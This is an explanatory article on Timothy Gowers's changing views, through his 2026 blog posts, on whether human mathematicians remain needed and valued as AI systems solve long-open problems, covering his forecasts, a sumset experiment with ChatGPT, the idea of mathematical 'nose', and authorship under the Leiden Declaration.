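# Timothy Gowers on the Role and Value of Human Mathematicians When AI Can Prove Theorems

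## Who Gowers is and what he has expected of machine proof

Timothy Gowers is a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in 1998. For more than 25 years he has expected computers to become better than people at proving theorems, and he runs a research group that has tried to make this happen. In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, using methods quite unlike those Gowers had worked on. He wrote a series of blog posts about what this meant for mathematicians. In them he asks whether people will still be needed to produce mathematics and, separately, whether human understanding of it would be worth keeping if they were not. His views changed during the year, sometimes within weeks, so the date of each statement matters.

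### Career and research group

Gowers won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1981 and finished his doctorate at Cambridge in 1990 under the combinatorialist Béla Bollobás, according to the encyclopedia entry *Timothy Gowers*. He first worked on Banach spaces, which are vector spaces, often infinite-dimensional, with a well-behaved notion of length. He applied combinatorics, the mathematics of finite structures such as graphs and sets of whole numbers, to these spaces, and built one with almost no symmetry. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, singles out Gowers's solution of the hyperplane problem, which asked whether an infinite-dimensional Banach space must have the same structure as its subspaces of one dimension fewer. Gowers also used methods from analysis in combinatorics, most famously in a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, the theorem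 that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains evenly spaced runs of every length.

He is now Professor of Combinatorics at the Collège de France in Paris and keeps a position at Cambridge, where he runs a group in automatic theorem proving. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs*, the group studies how human mathematicians find proofs and aims to get computers to follow the same processes.

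### Language models, proof assistants and autoformalization

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many of the recent advances in mathematics came from general-purpose LLMs with no special mathematical training.

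An LLM usually writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, where a mistake can go unnoticed. Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians mention most, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Translating a proof into such a language used to be slow work for specialists. In November 2023 Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a hard statement in combinatorics, in a 33-page paper, as Watkins (2025) recounts in *Proof assistants (part 2)*. Tao then organised volunteers, who translated the proof into Lean in about three weeks.

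In autoformalization, a computer does the translation. In July 2026 Gowers reported in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he had just formalized a complicated paper in Lean with a system called Aristotle, without needing to know any Lean. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind, because Lean certifies only the formal statement. But where autoformalization works, an expert no longer needs to vouch for each line of an AI proof, and much of what Gowers wrote in 2026 assumes this.

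### Forecasts from 2000 to 2025

Gowers's essay *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000) describes a future in which machines do the proving and mathematicians learn how to use them well and "to find interesting applications for them". The mathematician Michael Harris, who opposes the technology industry's plans for his subject, quotes the passage in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), published in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. Harris dates the vision to 1999 and adds that Gowers thought it very likely but was not "particularly happy" about it. Harris concedes that Gowers did not predict the total disappearance of mathematicians, though for his own purposes he counts a profession of machine operators as "a mathematics without mathematicians". Gowers's later forecasts go further than the essay did.

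On a panel at the British mathematicians' annual colloquium in spring 2015, Gowers said there was a good chance that human mathematicians would have made themselves redundant by the end of the century. Freiberger and Thomas (2015) paraphrase the remark in *The future of proof*. They report that he expected no role to remain exclusively human, because computers good enough to prove results would also become good at deciding which results to prove, and would then need no guidance.

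At the panel, Gowers based his argument on how people find proofs. He asked the audience to imagine a diligent but not especially bright student. An experienced teacher may feel that the way such a student finds a proof could be written down as a procedure, and a computer's position is not so different. Given a formal account of how people discover proofs and a well-organised database of known mathematics as background knowledge, computers might one day prove results as human mathematicians do.

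In the abstract of an undated Microsoft lecture, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers acknowledged a few successes in the field, among them a computer's proof of the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. But he called progress disappointing, and said that many problems within reach of an averagely good undergraduate were far beyond the best programs of the time. He favoured what he called the human-oriented approach, in which the programmer tries to make the computer mimic a mathematician's thinking.

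On 28 April 2022 Gowers set up a project on those lines. He said in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* that a grant from the Astera Institute would pay for up to about three PhD students and two postdocs, for about three years in the first instance. A 54-page manifesto accompanied the announcement. Although Gowers knew that machine learning had begun to affect the field, he chose to return to older methods. He wanted a program that would produce the kind of argument a good mathematician would give, not just certify that a statement is true. In September 2025 he reported in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* that the grant had funded several students and a couple of postdocs. The outside collaboration he had hoped for had mostly not happened, partly because his students needed their own work for their theses. The group next planned to build a database of proofs that would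 record how someone might have thought of each step, for training and testing AI systems.

The research group Epoch AI interviewed Gowers and three other mathematicians around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, released in late 2024. Gowers expected AI to match mathematicians eventually in every part of their work, which he said "would take the human out of the loop". He gave no date in the interview, but Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, guessed it would take about ten years. Tao thought unassisted AI research was very unlikely within three or four years, and possible within a decade only with massive investment. The four disagreed only about timing, since none thought full automation impossible, and Gowers's claim was less unusual among them than it had been in 2015.

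By 2025, Gowers was finding AI useful in his own research. In a Twitter post that year, he described noticing, partway through a proof, a statement that looked true and would help him if it were. He gave it to GPT-5 instead of trying to prove it himself, and had a proof in about 20 seconds. The proof used a lemma he had never heard of, and he estimated that finding an argument himself would have taken about an hour. He wrote that mathematicians seemed to have entered "the brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research but still needs them, which implies that he expected this era to end soon.

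### The posts of 2026

On 8 May 2026, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers announced "a fairly large revision" upwards in his estimate of LLMs. In about an hour the model had done research that he rated at PhD level, and he had contributed almost nothing to the mathematics. He guessed that by 2029, the earliest that someone starting a PhD in the next academic year will finish, the nature of mathematical research "will have changed out of all recognition". He cautioned that his comments would almost certainly go out of date within months, and that he did not know how far his experience in combinatorics, where work tends to start from a definite problem, would carry over to other fields. In his own recent collaborations, LLMs had made useful contributions but had not yet produced game-changing ideas. His forecast was about how research is done, and a mathematician could accept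 it and still expect to have a job in 2030.

Gowers gave his most careful forecast about AI surpassing people in his 26 July post on the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI and the values of mathematics that thousands of mathematicians have signed. He noticed that readers might think he took it for granted that LLMs would soon be better than humans at every aspect of solving problems, and maybe also at posing problems, building theories and formulating definitions. He did think that all of this would happen "at some point". Some people say that it will obviously happen within two to three years, but he wrote only that "it might happen as soon as that". He did not rule out that mathematicians would get lucky and do interesting work with AI assistance for quite a bit longer before AI stopped needing them. So he was nearly sure that it would happen, but two to three years was the early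 end of his range.

Seventeen days later, on 12 August, Gowers discussed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether people would go on making meaningful contributions to mathematical discovery. OpenAI had in the meantime announced solutions to ten well-known problems. He hoped people would, but refused to say that there was anything LLMs would never do. He thought it likely that they would do it all, and given the pace of the previous three years "it will probably happen quite soon". He allowed that LLMs might not clear one hurdle as straightforwardly as earlier ones. This was "nose", his term for the ability to judge whether a line of attack is getting anywhere. The August post doesn't put a number on "quite soon" or withdraw the range he gave in July, but it shifts his expectation towards the near end of that range.

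Press reports tended to make these statements sound more certain. Gowers introduced his May guess with "my guess is", but The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research* called it "His prediction" and said that those who begin a doctorate now "will see" research transformed by the time they finish. A report that he expects machines to overtake mathematicians soon could quote his August post, but it would have to leave out his "probably" and the possible hurdle he mentioned. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* represented that post more fairly by focusing on its main subject, the kinds of problem that LLMs solve.

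Gowers has consistently expected the same outcome, but he was very wrong about when it would come. In 2015 he gave mathematicians until about 2100. Eleven years later he thought 2028 or 2029 possible. He was also wrong about how machines would get there. The systems that exceeded his expectations did not depend on anyone first writing down how the diligent student finds a proof.

### His own stake

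Gowers has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, as he disclosed on 17 September 2026 in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, a post about a public protest by 25 winners of the medal. The company gives him early access to some models, typically a few days before release, and free use of its Pro models afterwards. It has never paid him. He said this in the hope, "perhaps naive", that readers would not dismiss his arguments on personal grounds. Free access to expensive tools is still a benefit, and readers may want to allow for it. His early access also explains how he saw so soon what the models could do.

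Gowers thinks his Cambridge group's work gives him more reason to be against AI, though some people take it as further evidence that he is on AI's side. The group set out to make computers prove interesting theorems by understanding how humans do so. LLMs now prove such theorems without that understanding, so one of the main motives for the work has gone. He calls this swallowing the "bitter lesson", a phrase from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with enough computing power keep beating methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Gowers says the group had always known this might happen but was surprised by how fast it did. In July he had said of his hope that his work would extend the range of problems a computer can solve, "That ship has sailed now, and that saddens me." He still considers it a valuable intellectual exercise to find out how people discover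 proofs, but he admits that research justified only as a study of human thought is "a tougher sell".

In the July post he also objected to his reputation as someone who celebrates these developments. When he calls an AI solution "remarkable" on Twitter, he means only that it surprised him very much. Twice he had seen GPT 5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he was fond of and had thought hard about with much younger collaborators. It felt "very strange and not particularly pleasant". He was also quite pleased to see the problems solved, and compared this mixture of feelings to what he has often felt when another mathematician solves a problem before he does. He would have preferred slower progress but saw no practical way to slow it down, and thought the best course was probably to face the changes, make the most of the benefits and limit the damage.

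### The AI results of 2026

The Plus magazine article *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the start of the turmoil among mathematicians to about mid-May, a week after Gowers's first post of the year on LLMs. His posts on the subject from May to September came before the last two results below, so the forecasts in them don't reflect either.

- May: an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called such results stunning, but still held in August that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".
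- August: OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not moved for at least a decade. The company put the cost at under $2,000 each, as Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, without disclosing how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Gowers picked out two of the ten. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. The other was a proof that the multicolour Ramsey numbers for triangles grow faster than exponentially, which he had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.
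- September: OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize version of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Open letters and declarations from mathematicians had been appearing for months, and Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, describes a sharp rise in their intensity after the announcement.
- October: on the 6th OpenAI released more than 700 research papers at once. The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, called the release a watershed in the history of mathematics. He also found the papers "atrociously written", poor at crediting earlier work and in some cases wrong.
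- November: the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, was the latest to fall. Anthropic had published an unsuccessful attempt by its model Claude in the summer. By 27 November Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, could list the hypothesis among the long-standing problems that mathematicians had resolved with substantial help from AI.

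## Would human mathematicians become obsolete?

Mathematicians could become obsolete in three senses. The world might no longer need them to prove theorems, because AI does it better. It might no longer need them to choose which questions and directions to pursue. Or mathematicians might lose any reason to do mathematics. They would not necessarily lose that reason if they were no longer needed, since people can keep doing something after machines surpass them at it. Gowers's observations in 2026 are most directly relevant to proving theorems.

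### The sumset experiment

The experiment behind Gowers's upward revision of 8 May used problems about sumsets posed by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. The sumset of a set of integers consists of every total you can get by adding two of its members or adding a member to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has five sums (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4), and {0, 1, 3} has six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Three integers always give either five or six sums. In general, a set of k integers can have any number of sums from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2, so ten integers can have anywhere from 19 to 55.

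Nathanson asked how large the integers in a set of k must be for the set of their sums to reach every possible size. He had shown that integers up to 2^k − 1 are enough, which is about a million for k = 20, and wondered whether anyone could improve on this. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find a construction in which the integers grow only in proportion to k², and Gowers convinced himself that the argument was correct. Only the constant factor can be improved further. Two integers between 0 and N have a sum between 0 and 2N, so N must be at least about k²/4 to fit k(k + 1)/2 different sums.

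Nathanson's method in effect combines an evenly spaced run of numbers, whose sums overlap as much as possible, with a Sidon set, whose sums are all different. His Sidon set consists of powers of 2, and the model improved on his result simply by replacing it with a much more compact one of a well-known kind. Gowers thinks this swap becomes obvious only after someone has redescribed Nathanson's proof in these terms, and he could not tell whether the model had done that.

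Gowers expected less from the next problem, which concerns sums of h terms instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already worked out which sizes are possible for large sets, but his constructions needed integers that grow exponentially with k. The model first improved on this exponential bound, then reached a polynomial bound after more prompts, meaning that for each h the integers grow no faster than a fixed power of k. The model spent just under two hours in total, more than half of it writing up the results.

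Rajagopal thought the first improvement was routine and the second was "quite impressive". His own sets had used geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which four copies of any term add up to the next. These coincidences give the sumset the size he wanted, but the terms soon become enormous. The model replaced the series with pairs of numbers, u and 4u, and chose the values of u so that almost no other coincidences occur among them. This keeps about half of the useful coincidences and makes the numbers far smaller. As far as Rajagopal could tell, the idea was completely original, and he would have been very proud to come up with it after a week or two. The rest of the model's proof closely followed his.

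Gowers called the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". It relied too heavily on Rajagopal's ideas to be amazing, but a student would have needed a lot of time to digest Rajagopal's paper, look for places to tighten it and learn the algebra.

Gowers said his own mathematical input was zero, but people did supply the questions. Rajagopal recalls asking the model, through Gowers, whether smaller numbers could imitate his geometric series. He didn't know whether this was possible, but the question identified the step that needed improving. Gowers had also picked a favourable source of problems, because papers like Nathanson's raise more questions than their authors have time to think about, and some of those questions are likely to be fairly easy.

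### The bar for contributing

Supervisors have traditionally given beginners fairly easy open questions. Solving an officially open problem, even a gentle one, greatly encourages a new researcher. Gowers concluded that supervisors could no longer rely on this practice. Until then, it had been enough to prove something new that at least somebody found interesting. "The lower bound for contributing to mathematics", he wrote, would now be to prove something that LLMs can't prove.

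He qualified this in two ways. First, beginners can use LLMs too, so their task is to prove, with an LLM, something that the LLM could not prove alone. This makes things easier only as long as the person adds something. Second, he was unsure about fields that are less tied to definite problems than combinatorics is. People in those fields may start with a circle of ideas and see where it leads. To do that well, they have to tell interesting observations from uninteresting ones, and in May it was not obvious to him how good LLMs would be at this.

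A standard based on what LLMs can't do rises with every new model. In October it affected mathematicians who were well into their careers. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who works on probability, on the many papers OpenAI had just released. They claimed to settle every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, including in his grant proposals. He had expected to see a few of them on the list, "But not all of them. Not all at once."

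### Nose and the search tree

In August Gowers tried to identify what LLMs still lacked. He noted that nearly all their most famous results were examples or counterexamples. Someone had asked whether an object of a certain kind exists, and the model had found one. He doubted that LLMs have any special affinity for such questions. Mathematicians look for objects at almost every stage of almost every proof, for instance when they need a stronger statement to make an induction work. He thought it more likely that only some ways of finding examples suit LLMs.

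To find a mathematical object with a given property, you can try the standard examples, or choose an object at random and show that it will probably have the property. These methods suit LLMs, which have wide knowledge and are willing to make many attempts. You can also leave the object unspecified, start proving that it has the property, and use each difficulty to narrow down what the object must be like. Or you can make a guess, work out why it fails and correct it. For these last two methods, you need to judge whether the approach is likely to be fruitful, which Gowers calls "nose".

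Nose matters because the possible steps in a proof form a search tree, in which every step opens up new choices and the number of paths grows quickly. In an invented example, not from Gowers, a twelve-step proof with ten options at each step has a trillion possible paths. A mathematician who can safely discard all but two options at each step has only 4,096 to try. A computer that tries a million paths a second would still get through the trillion in under twelve days, so at this depth speed can make up for poor judgement. For a twenty-step proof, the same computer would need about three million years to try every path, but it could search the mathematician's pruned tree of about a million paths in roughly a second.

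Gowers therefore expected that any advantage people kept would be on problems whose trees are deep and have many branches. He thought LLMs might have succeeded so far by methods that would be hopelessly inefficient for a person, and that their speed and knowledge might have hidden this inefficiency.

Gowers's evidence was mostly impressions, and he did not claim that it was scientific. When he discussed open problems with GPT 5.6 Pro, its suggestions often sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its replies also claimed to reduce his question to a much narrower one, which he found encouraging at first, but less so after five such reductions had led to no obvious progress. Experts who looked closely at the celebrated AI solutions often said that the approach was not all that novel, and that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint. For a proper test,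 Gowers suggested giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that had been partly shielded from the mathematical literature, and checking whether the problems they solved had anything in common.

He gave two reasons why training might not produce nose. The first is that LLMs learn from published proofs, from which authors have removed the dead ends. Human mathematicians don't see much of each other's dead ends either, but they pick up the skill by doing research themselves. A model rewarded in training for solving problems also learns by doing, so the first reason applies less well to it. The second reason applies better. A system with huge knowledge and speed can earn its rewards without pruning, so its training gives it no incentive to learn how. Gowers wondered whether developers could change this by penalising a model for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the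 answer from the literature.

Gowers did not mean any of this as a permanent limit. In the same post, he said that LLMs might have instincts as good as people's within a year or two, simply because of how they are trained.

He also said that a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that they had it. The problem is to find the largest number of points you can choose in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three of them lie on a line. The solution improved enormously on the earlier bounds, using a method completely unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. Many people then worked out what else the method could do. An AI proof would have to be similarly hard to find by accident, and it should seem beautiful and natural in hindsight.

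This standard is demanding. It is also hard to apply, because an idea that looks original may already be in the model's training data. The Next Web predicted that once somebody published a candidate, people would argue about whether the idea was already there.

### The proofs of October and November

Gowers offered the August post as a record of how things looked early that month, and parts of it dated quickly. He had argued that LLMs could not yet be better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, because at their speed they would then be producing much more of a flood of results. Eight weeks later, in October, OpenAI released such a flood. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results across 719 files in that release. This doesn't show that LLMs had acquired nose, but it removes one of his reasons for thinking they lacked something.

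Experts disagree more about whether anyone can tell where the ideas came from than about how good they are. Calegari complains about the papers but finds "some tremendous ideas" in them. Huiberts says that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI did not bother with proper attribution. Without that attribution, a reader who wants to apply the cap-set test has to trace the ideas' sources alone.

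Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his own account of the work. Alpöge says he set out to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them "new and shocking", and guided Claude to the right situation in which to try them. From then on, he says, Claude left him in awe, and near the end it "far outpaced" him.

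The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov about an analogue of the hypothesis in which certain functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected that length to astonish other mathematicians.

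In Alpöge's account, a person chose the line of attack, where pruning saves the most work, and the model then made suggestions that astonished an expert. This is only one account, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but the model he describes did more than the brute-force work that Gowers had tentatively assigned to LLMs in August.

The proof can't yet pass the rest of the cap-set test, because nobody has digested it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. There is no accompanying paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said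 a paper would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000.

Alpöge says that he made the proof long partly for fun and that most of it is probably unnecessary. Its length is therefore poor evidence about how Claude found it, and doesn't confirm that LLMs don't prune. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until somebody does, it is too early to say whether the method will come to seem natural or be useful elsewhere.

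The need for human provers now depends less on whether LLMs have nose than it did in August. If Claude had it, the hurdle Gowers described is gone. If Claude managed without it, then search and knowledge can achieve much more than he supposed, and few of the problems people care about still require humans. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result to Move 37, the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised a Go champion in 2016, and suggests that producing mathematics may stop being a significant bottleneck.

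### Choosing the questions

The most popular suggestion is that, if machines do the proving, people will decide what to prove. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) shares a report by the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body. According to the report's summary, identifying promising questions and providing key ideas are among the kinds of human expertise that "will remain essential" as AI takes on more of the technical work.

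Gowers has a general reply to claims like this. He wrote in July that whenever anyone proposes a future role for people, a pessimistic side of him asks, "why do you think that AI wouldn't be able to do it?" He first asked this about his own suggestion that mathematicians might select and explain the best of what AI produces. The question is just as awkward for the Academy, because picking out a promising research question takes much the same judgement as picking out a promising line of attack. Anyone who expects LLMs to acquire one of these skills should hesitate to rule out the other, and Gowers's July forecast covered both.

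The question puts the burden of proof on the optimist, but it isn't evidence that AI will succeed. People posed the questions in the sumset experiment, and most of the AI results that made news in 2026 answered questions mathematicians had asked long before. Gowers observed in July that mathematicians had a lot of power over the technology companies, because when they say a system does X but not Y, the company feels challenged to do Y. This influence depends on the companies wanting mathematicians' approval, so mathematicians could keep it for a while even after AI had become good at posing questions.

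Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, is more certain than Gowers. He said he was "quite confident" that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Gowers's forecast of the same week allowed for a longer wait. When the interviewer suggested that AI might never be good at building theories, Tsimerman answered that people had said the same about mathematics in general, and then about research. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but it doesn't show that AI has no limits. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought at the time that the evidence fitted either outcome.

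Yu Deng, who won the medal alongside Tsimerman, expects AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He thinks people will invent the theories and frameworks while AI fills in the technical details, and as AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Mathematicians have done this with earlier kinds of automation, and few now think of long calculations as research. But this works only if some work is left for people after each redefinition, and Gowers asks why any should be. Jordan Ellenberg, who made a similar argument in a 2014 book, made an exception for the case in which machines completely surpass human mental powers.

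In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued on Schneier on Security that AI's results so far were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. The unit distance result, for example, drew on algebraic number theory, and a specialist in that subject who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. They had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, which experienced mathematicians can do.

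This is close to Gowers's view of the same month, and it has aged similarly. The Riemann proof may turn out to contain such a framework, or to be an enormously elaborate extension of Stepanov's idea. In any case, Schneier and his co-author did not expect the human lead to last. They guessed that AI would become capable of this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later".

Other answers propose work for mathematicians instead of competing with AI to prove theorems. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that AI will reorient the profession, not make it obsolete. The tasks they propose for mathematicians, with AI's help, include interpreting what AI produces and repairing and formalizing the existing literature. Gowers's question can quickly come to apply to such tasks too, since the Aristotle system was already doing formalization for him in July.

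Calegari's argument is about mathematics itself and doesn't depend on any weakness in AI. He says a field's central problems only mark the natural boundaries of what people understand. OpenAI's October papers made little progress on the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures in his own area. Even if they had solved all of it, he thinks, saying that number theory was finished would be as naive as saying that the periodic table finished chemistry. For more than 30 years he has been inspired by Apéry's proof that 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes of the positive whole numbers, is irrational. He values the proof's hint of a deeper theory, and he hopes AI will free mathematicians from being stuck at the first natural conjecture they can't prove.

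This makes it unlikely that mathematics will run out of questions. But an AI that could solve the Langlands program might also see what to ask next, so people may not be the ones to find them. Mathematicians may also lose interest in the questions that remain, as in Calegari's own historical example. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that he and his colleagues had classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, although others needed two more decades to complete one case. Rich questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all, but with the famous problem gone, most mathematicians turned their attention elsewhere.

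## Why struggle with a problem, and who should get the credit?

Gowers sometimes gets emails from people who are drawn to mathematical research but unsure whether it still makes sense. In his post of 8 May 2026, he told them he thought there was still a great deal of value in struggling with a mathematics problem, but that anyone hoping for immortality should understand that it might not be available for much longer. He added that his answer might well change.

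### Pleasure, fame and insight

Solving a problem can be very satisfying even when somebody already knows the answer. Gowers did not think this satisfaction was enough to justify spending several years of your life on "this peculiar activity". In July he asked whether the pleasure could justify resisting AI that does mathematics faster. He said he would be sad to lose a way of life that had sustained him for forty years, but he worried about arguing that everyone should forgo the easy way because a tiny fraction of the world's population loves taking far longer.

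In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász takes a similar view, though he admits that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". He also notes that mathematicians developed large parts of the subject because they found it beautiful, and that many of the results later proved useful. Work that a few people did for pleasure has therefore benefited everyone else, but this is a weaker reason to defend such work once a machine can supply the results.

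Gowers expected fame to disappear as a reason to struggle with a problem. He wrote that the era in which you could have your name forever attached to a theorem or definition "may well be close to its end" for everybody, not only for beginners. He imagined a mathematician who solves a major problem through a long exchange with an LLM. The mathematician gives useful guidance, but the main ideas and all the technical work come from the LLM. Gowers did not think people would regard this as a major achievement by the mathematician.

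He thought insight was a better reason. Solving hard problems teaches you how problem solving works, at least in your own area, in a way that reading other people's solutions doesn't. He expected this to make people better at solving problems with AI and to equip them for other kinds of work.

### An attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem

In his September post on the Fields medallists' letter, Gowers illustrated how much a person can learn from a problem without solving it. At about 11 he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for any whole number n greater than 2, no nth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two others. He decided to start with cubes, unaware that Euler had dealt with that case more than 200 years earlier. He then simplified the problem further, trying to show that the difference between two consecutive cubes is never itself a cube.

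The differences between the successive cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Gowers stared at numbers like these, then thought to take the differences of the differences, which are 12, 18 and 24 and go up by 6 each time. By experimenting with other powers, he found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach a sequence in which every term is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. That is 6 for cubes and 24 for fourth powers.

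None of this led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But when his teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had spent hours playing with them. He warns that he has partly reconstructed the story from a few memories that are half a century old.

The boy gained from the attempt even though he failed and Euler had already found the answer. A machine that knew the answer would therefore not have made the attempt worthless, as long as he didn't ask it too soon. However, the story is better evidence about learning mathematics than about research. It shows why a child or a student should struggle with problems, but not whether an adult should spend years on one that an LLM could solve in an afternoon.

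### If AI no longer needs guidance

Gowers supported his claim about using AI well with two comparisons. Very good coders are better than weaker ones at vibe coding (getting an AI to write a program by describing what you want). People with a solid grasp of arithmetic are better at using calculators, especially at noticing when an answer looks wrong.

The calculator comparison doesn't fully support Gowers's argument. You can spot a calculator's wrong answer with ordinary school arithmetic, without years of practice at long division. In mathematics, a proof assistant also does much of this checking.

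The comparison with coders is closer, and the May experiment gives it some support, since Rajagopal had spent a summer on the sumset problem and knew what to ask. But such experience is an advantage only while human guidance improves the result. If the early end of Gowers's July forecast is right, a student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 could finish just as skill at guiding AI stopped being useful.

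The benefit for other work may last longer. Etingof and Gerovitch note that people who leave academia with a mathematics PhD have had excellent job prospects, and they expect employers to keep needing analytical skills. This assumes that AI able to do research mathematics alone would leave plenty of analytical work for people elsewhere. They also argue, without relying on that assumption, that society should support mathematicians as it maintains fire departments, because nobody can predict which expertise society will need, and expertise takes years to build and constant exercise to keep. This is a good reason for a country to keep some mathematicians, but less of a reason for any particular person to become one.

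*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) accepts that judgement, synthesis and even intellectual agency may not remain uniquely human. It argues that if people value a living mathematical culture, they must keep exercising these abilities even where machines are as good or better. No advance in AI can refute this argument, because it rests on the value of people having these abilities, not on what they produce with them. But it will persuade only people who already think the culture is worth keeping. Gowers is one of them, though in May he recommended insight mainly for its uses. Without those uses, and unless a person's understanding also matters to other people, a solver is left with only private satisfaction, which Gowers had already judged insufficient.

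### The Leiden Declaration

Fame and careers in mathematics both depend on the custom that a theorem belongs to named people. Gowers questioned this custom most directly in his July post on the Leiden Declaration. The declaration grew out of a conference on mechanization and mathematical research at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025, which Gowers attended with about 60 others. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, recalls that he and 15 other participants began drafting it at the end of that week. They published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

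Many newspapers presented it as a reaction to OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture two weeks earlier. Harris denies this in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. The drafters had been discussing the release date for more than a month, and none of them knew OpenAI's announcement was coming.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) lists five values that its drafters want to preserve:

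- Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and show why a result is true.
- Specific authors take credit for each result and responsibility for its correctness.
- Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
- Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
- Mathematics produces understanding and judgement in communities that direct their own research.

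The drafters believe that AI threatens all five, and that it often harms students and early-career mathematicians the most. One of their recommendations is to "affirm the humanity of authorship". They write that credit and responsibility should stay with people because AI may obscure but does not replace "the collective human labor behind a result".

Gowers was very glad that the declaration existed and agreed with almost all of its eleven recommendations for individual mathematicians. He didn't sign it because he was unsure about several things it asserts confidently, mainly human authorship. He also doubted whether "proper evaluation" exists, since two mathematicians can disagree about the significance of a result without either being clearly wrong. He would be pleased if a flood of AI papers made the present journal system unsustainable, as long as something better organised than a free-for-all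 replaced it. He worried more that researchers without access to good LLMs would fall behind than that AI would disrupt hiring and funding, which he already found problematic.

### Theorems without owners

Gowers based his objection on an imagined future in which AI reads the literature and solves many of the problems it finds there. The proofs are autoformalized, so nobody seriously doubts them. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. In case someone objected that the proofs could be unreadable, he also assumed that an LLM could explain them very well, in as much or as little detail as you like. He asked whether mathematicians should resist such a future, and why. The obvious reason was the loss of fun, but he had found that reason weak.

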